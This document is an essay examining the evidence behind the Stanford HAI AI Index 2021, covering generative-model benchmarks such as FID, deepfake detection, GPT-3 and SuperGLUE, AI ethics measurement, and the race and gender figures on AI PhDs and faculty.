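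The organisers also counted attendance in different ways. One conference reported the number of users on its online platform, and another reported registrations. A third estimated its attendance at 450, because some people may have joined through anonymous Zoom accounts. Watching one recorded talk at home is also a much smaller commitment than travelling to a conference for a week. The figures are reasonable evidence that online conferences reached more people, as the organisers also reported, but they don't show that the number of active AI researchers grew at a similar rate.

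## Generative models, ethics and diversity

Stanford HAI's third takeaway, "Generative everything", is about whether people can tell AI-made text, audio and images from the real thing, but most of the evidence in the technical chapter does not measure this.

### Images, deepfakes and audio

The main measure for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its features. The method then compares the numbers for a set of real pictures (r) with those for a set of generated ones (g):

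FID = ‖μᵣ − μg‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σg − 2(ΣᵣΣg)^½)

Here μ is the average of a set and Σ is its covariance, which describes how the numbers vary together. Lower scores are better, and two identical sets score 0. In 2020 the best system scored 25.4 on STL-10, a standard collection of photographs.

Stanford HAI acknowledged that FID has drawbacks, chiefly that it relies entirely on a computer model to assess the images. No FID score marks the point where people start mistaking generated images for photographs, so a score of 25.4 neither supports nor contradicts the takeaway. In another method, Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation (HYPE), people judge the images. It is slower and more expensive, and the technical chapter has no HYPE scores.

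A row of computer-generated faces from 2014 to 2020 comes closest to evidence of how people perceive generated images. Stanford HAI noted that by 2018 the faces were so good that people struggled to see further progress. These were the best examples from each period, though, and typical ones may have been much easier to recognize as generated.

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, created in September 2019, tested how well computers could detect deepfakes, which put one person's face onto another's in a photograph or film. Entrants trained and tested their programs on about 100,000 clips. For each clip, a program gives a probability p that the clip is fake. The penalty is −ln(p) if the clip is fake and −ln(1−p) if it is real, and the average penalty is called the log loss. A program that always answers 50% has a log loss of 0.69.

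The best log loss for deepfake detection fell by about 0.5 between December 2019 and March 2020, to 0.19. The leading entry therefore went from little better than a coin toss to typically giving the right answer a probability of about 83%. This progress was fast, but without a comparison with human viewers, it doesn't show that people were struggling to spot deepfakes. Programs trained on these clips might also do worse on deepfakes made by newer methods.

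The chapter gives no data to support the claim about audio. Its speech tests cover transcription and speaker identification, and none measures how convincing synthetic speech is.

### GPT-3 and the supply of tests

For text, the main evidence is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI unveiled in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Users could give GPT-3 a new task without further training by describing the task, with or without worked examples. Its average accuracy over 42 benchmarks was 42.6% with no examples, 51.0% with one and 57.4% with a few. Larger versions of the model did better and gained more from the examples.

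These averages are hard to interpret because they combine tests of very different difficulty. They also measure whether answers are correct, and a correct answer can still be easy to recognise as a machine's. Stanford HAI's commentary was more careful than its takeaway. GPT-3 beat specially trained models on some tasks but not on others, and it could produce racist, sexist and false text. Few organisations could afford to train such a model.

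GPT-3 fell short on tests including SuperGLUE, which averages scores from several tests of English comprehension. SuperGLUE came out in May 2019 as a harder replacement for GLUE, which was only a year old. By January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa model had scored 90.3, compared with 89.8 for people. Stanford HAI pointed out that people could still be better at some of the individual tasks. Models took 25 months to pass the human score on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. They took ten months on the second version, which added over 50,000 unanswerable questions.

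Stanford HAI concluded that language models were outrunning the tests for them. This was not yet true of tests that combine language with pictures. The best system in 2020 answered 76.4% of questions about images correctly, while people managed 80.8%. On a harder test, which also asks for the reason behind each answer, it scored 70.5 against a human 85. (Stanford HAI described the 70.5 as a 60.2% increase on the top competitor of 2019, but that is the increase on the 2018 score of 44.)

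Later editions have supported the warning about tests. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* listed saturation on traditional benchmarks among its highlights. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* named three more saturated tests: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and HumanEval for programming. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that progress was outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it, and that the reliability of those evaluations was increasingly in question.

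*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports rapid progress on even the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When this level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

### AlphaFold and theorem proving

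Stanford HAI asked experts for the most impressive AI advance of 2020. Most often they named GPT-3 and AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. (The summary of their answers calls AlphaFold "a model for molecular assay", which is wrong, because an assay is a laboratory test.)

The evidence for AlphaFold comes from CASP, a competition held every two years. Teams receive protein sequences and predict each protein's structure, which laboratories have determined by experiment but the teams have not seen. Each prediction gets a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the real structure. AlphaFold won in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, with top scores on some of the hardest proteins. Because the teams could not train on the answers, these results are stronger evidence than most of the benchmark results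 in the chapter.

Automated theorem proving looked much less promising. Progress had slowed since 2015, and Suttner, Sutcliffe and Perrault saw no sign of a recent breakthrough. They described two central difficulties: picking the useful axioms out of a large set, and deciding at each step which formula to work on next. Researchers had begun to apply machine learning to both, which the three called "a potential game-changer".

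That remark has held up better than the trend. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude is a language model, while the 2021 analysis covered specialised proving programs. The slowdown was probably real, but it was a poor predictor of what AI would soon do in mathematics.

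### What the Index counted in AI ethics

The eighth takeaway, that AI ethics "lacks benchmarks and consensus", is based on a chapter that mostly counts publications. The AI Ethics Lab in Boston found 117 documents setting out AI principles from 2015 to 2020. Companies issued the most. Europe and Central Asia produced 52, North America 41, and East Asia and the Pacific 14. (A call-out in the March copy gives 44 and 30 for the first two regions, which the November file corrected.) These counts don't measure whether anyone follows the principles. Stanford HAI reported that critics consider the principles vague, mostly non-binding and little help to people trying to apply them.

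NetBase Quid, which also supplied the investment figures, searched 60,000 English-language news sources and more than 500,000 blogs. It found 3,047 articles from 2020 that discussed AI along with terms such as "fairness", "privacy" or "human rights". Of these articles, 21% covered guidelines and frameworks, 20% research and education, and 20% facial recognition. The biggest single story was the European Commission's white paper on AI, with 5.9%. Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, came second with 3.5%, even though it happened in December.

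VentureBeat misread this analysis. It reported the 60,000 news sources as 60,000 stories and said AI ethics was among the most popular AI topics of 2020. Quid's percentages are shares of articles about AI ethics, so they can't show how popular the subject was compared with other AI news.

Prates and colleagues at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil searched paper titles at leading AI, machine learning and robotics conferences for ethics-related words. They found 70 matching titles for 2019. Stanford HAI wrote that the number of these papers had more than doubled "from 2015 to 2020", although the chart stops at 2019. Conferences also grew in those years, and the average number of matches per paper stayed low at all six large conferences shown.

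A search of paper titles misses a lot of work on ethics. In 2020 NeurIPS began asking researchers for a statement on the broader impacts of their work, which a title search wouldn't find. Researchers could also submit papers on ethics to new specialist conferences. For the 2022 edition of the report, Stanford HAI looked at such conferences and found that publications on fairness and transparency had increased fivefold since 2014.

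Eleven of the 18 departments covered by the university questionnaire hosted talks or panels on AI ethics, and seven had separate courses on it. The form did not list ethics lessons within ordinary computing courses as an option, so departments had to write them in under "Others", and some probably didn't. A European Commission study found that ethics, defined broadly to include security and safety, made up 14% of the content of specialised AI programmes in the European Union.

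### Why the field lacked benchmarks

These counts all measure attention to ethics, not whether AI systems treat people fairly or whether the debate changes how companies build them. Stanford HAI wanted to measure how public discussion of technology relates to the technology's development, and was surprised by how little data it found. It argued that policymakers find it easier to manage what they can measure.

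The chapter mentions one exception, a NIST study of bias in face recognition, and refers readers to the technical chapter. But the NIST chart there breaks the results down by type of photograph, not by race or sex. The technical chapter also describes a better example. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of 42 white and 73 Black speakers. On average the services made 19 errors per hundred words for white speakers and 35 for Black speakers. So researchers could already measure some kinds of unfairness precisely, but they lacked an agreed set of tests for doing so.

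Clark made a similar point to VentureBeat. He wanted developers to run the same tests on every system, because without them discussion of bias would stay "really fuzzy" and people who preferred to ignore the problem could keep ignoring it. He also hoped new benchmarks would reflect people's values and measure progress on large problems such as deforestation. "We're running out of tests as fast as we can build them," he said. VentureBeat presented his comments as part of a wider call for better tests in language, computer vision and ethics.

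The takeaway also states that researchers and civil society consider AI ethics more important than companies do, but the ethics chapter has no survey in which all three groups answered the same questions. McKinsey's survey gives this claim some indirect support, since companies paid little attention to fairness, and fewer considered personal privacy a relevant risk in 2020 than in 2019. In the survey results in the 2022 edition, 29% of respondents recognised fairness as a risk of adopting AI, but only 19% were doing anything about it.

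Later editions did find benchmarks, and in 2022 Stanford HAI added a chapter on technical measures of ethics. It showed that a 280-billion-parameter language model built in 2021 produced 29% more toxic text in tests than a much smaller model from 2018. It also showed that CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, misclassified images of Black people as nonhuman at more than twice the rate for any other race. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) included two tests of truthfulness, TruthfulQA and HaluEval.

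These tests provide much of what Clark asked for, though the doubts about reliability in the 2026 edition apply to benchmarks generally. They don't connect public debate with technological development, and perhaps no benchmark could. Incident counts are also limited, because they can't separate wider use of AI from greater awareness. Stanford HAI interpreted the growth in misuse it reported in the 2023 edition as a sign of both.

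### Race and ethnicity of new PhDs

According to the fourth takeaway, 45% of new US-resident AI PhDs in 2019 were white, 2.4% were African American and 3.2% were Hispanic. The figures come from the Taulbee Survey of computing departments, where the white share is 45.6%. The takeaway does not mention that the race or ethnicity of 24.8% was unknown. The middle column below excludes that group by dividing the other shares by 0.752. The last column makes the same adjustment for all new computing PhDs living in the United States, 8.5% of whom were of unknown race or ethnicity.

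| Race or ethnicity | AI PhDs, as published | AI PhDs, without unknowns | All computing PhDs, without unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45.6% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Asian | 22.4% | 29.8% | 26.7% |
| Hispanic | 3.2% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Black or African American | 2.4% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Multiracial | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.9% |

The calculation assumes that the unknown graduates have the same mix of backgrounds as the rest. If white graduates were less likely to state their race, for example, the true white share would be higher than 61%. Without any assumption, it could be anywhere from 45.6% to 70.4%. Stanford HAI declined to compare AI with computing as a whole because of the unknowns. The adjusted figures are not evidence that AI was less diverse than the rest of computing, but it may have been.

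The numbers of people are also very small. All the published AI percentages are multiples of 0.8%, as they would be if the group had 125 graduates, of whom 57 were white, 28 Asian, four Hispanic, three Black, two multiracial and 31 unknown. A total of 350 new AI PhDs, 225 of them international, would also match the published international share of 64.3%. If this reconstruction is right, one more Black graduate would have raised the Black share from 2.4% to about 3.2%.

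Black and Hispanic graduates are clearly underrepresented, since roughly one American in eight is Black and nearly one in five is Hispanic. The 2019 figures were not unusual. Over ten years, Black graduates averaged 3.1% of new computing PhDs among US residents, and Hispanic graduates averaged 3.3%.

These figures exclude international students, who make up almost two thirds of new AI PhDs. In its announcement, Stanford HAI wrongly applied the percentages for US residents to all graduates "who stayed in the United States". Most foreign graduates stayed too, so they would outnumber the US residents in that group. The announcement also gave the Black share as 2.5%, which is the figure for all computing PhDs. In its chart summary, Stanford HAI wrote that over half of new computing PhDs were white, again without mentioning that this covers only US residents.

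### Women and university faculty

Women made up 22.1% of new AI PhDs and 20.3% of new computer science PhDs in North America in 2019. The main text gives the ten-year average as 18.3%, but the chapter's highlights give it as "less than 18%". VentureBeat reported 18% without explaining that it was an average, which made the latest share look lower than it was.

The data on professors come from HAI's own questionnaire, which only 18 of 73 universities answered. Seventeen gave figures on gender, and 110 of their 685 tenure-track faculty, or 16.1%, were women. These must be computer science faculty in general, as the chart's title and the chapter highlights indicate. The text describes them as faculty who mainly research AI, but the 18 universities had only 167 such people between them.

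At the 15 universities that answered the question on race, 67.0% of faculty were white, 14.3% Asian, 0.8% Hispanic and 0.6% Black. Ten of the 18 universities in the survey are outside the United States, including two each in China, Germany and Russia, so there is no obvious population to compare these shares with. Universities that collect such data may also differ from those that don't.

LinkedIn compared how common AI skills were among working men and women in 12 countries. Women had the lower rate in most of them, with India, South Korea, Singapore and Australia closest to parity. Members list these skills themselves, so part of the gap could come from how men and women describe their work.

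### Data from affinity groups

Three organisations that support under-represented groups in AI supplied further data. Women in Machine Learning, founded in 2006, runs a yearly workshop at NeurIPS. Stanford HAI reported that participation grew from under 200 in 2014 to 925 in 2020, though the 2020 figure is an estimate of how many people opened the online platform. Workshop attendance was about 10% of NeurIPS attendance from 2016 to 2019, but about 4% in 2020, when NeurIPS reported 22,011 attendees. Attendance also doesn't measure the number of women in the field, and about a tenth of the participants who shared their details were men.

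Gebru and Rediet Abebe founded Black in AI in 2017. Its workshop at NeurIPS had 2.6 times as many attendees and submitted papers in 2019 as in 2017, and 2.1 times as many accepted papers, so the acceptance rate must have fallen by about a fifth. The announcement described these papers as "accepted at NeurIPS", but they were accepted at the workshop, which is much less competitive than the main conference.

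Queer in AI's 2020 membership survey is the only one of these sources with data on people's experiences. Of about 100 respondents, 81.4% called a lack of role models an obstacle and 70.9% a lack of community. More than 40% had experienced discrimination or harassment as a queer person at work or school. VentureBeat reported this as "roughly half", apparently by combining it with the nearly half who mentioned a lack of inclusiveness. Members chose whether to answer, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to do so, or may already have left the field, so the survey is weak evidence of how common harassment is, though good evidence that it occurs.

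Grosz found the Index's increased attention to diversity encouraging. She told Stanford HAI that diversifying the field was essential for AI systems that "work for all of society". The diversity chapter similarly links a narrow workforce to unjust outcomes but has no data to test that link. Stanford HAI admitted that the lack of public demographic data limited any such analysis. The chapter also leaves out disability and doesn't examine combinations such as race and gender, so it has no figure for Black women.

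Stanford HAI promised to address those gaps in future editions, but the 2022 edition had no separate diversity chapter and moved the figures from Women in Machine Learning to the chapter on research and development. A diversity chapter returned in the 2023 and 2024 editions.
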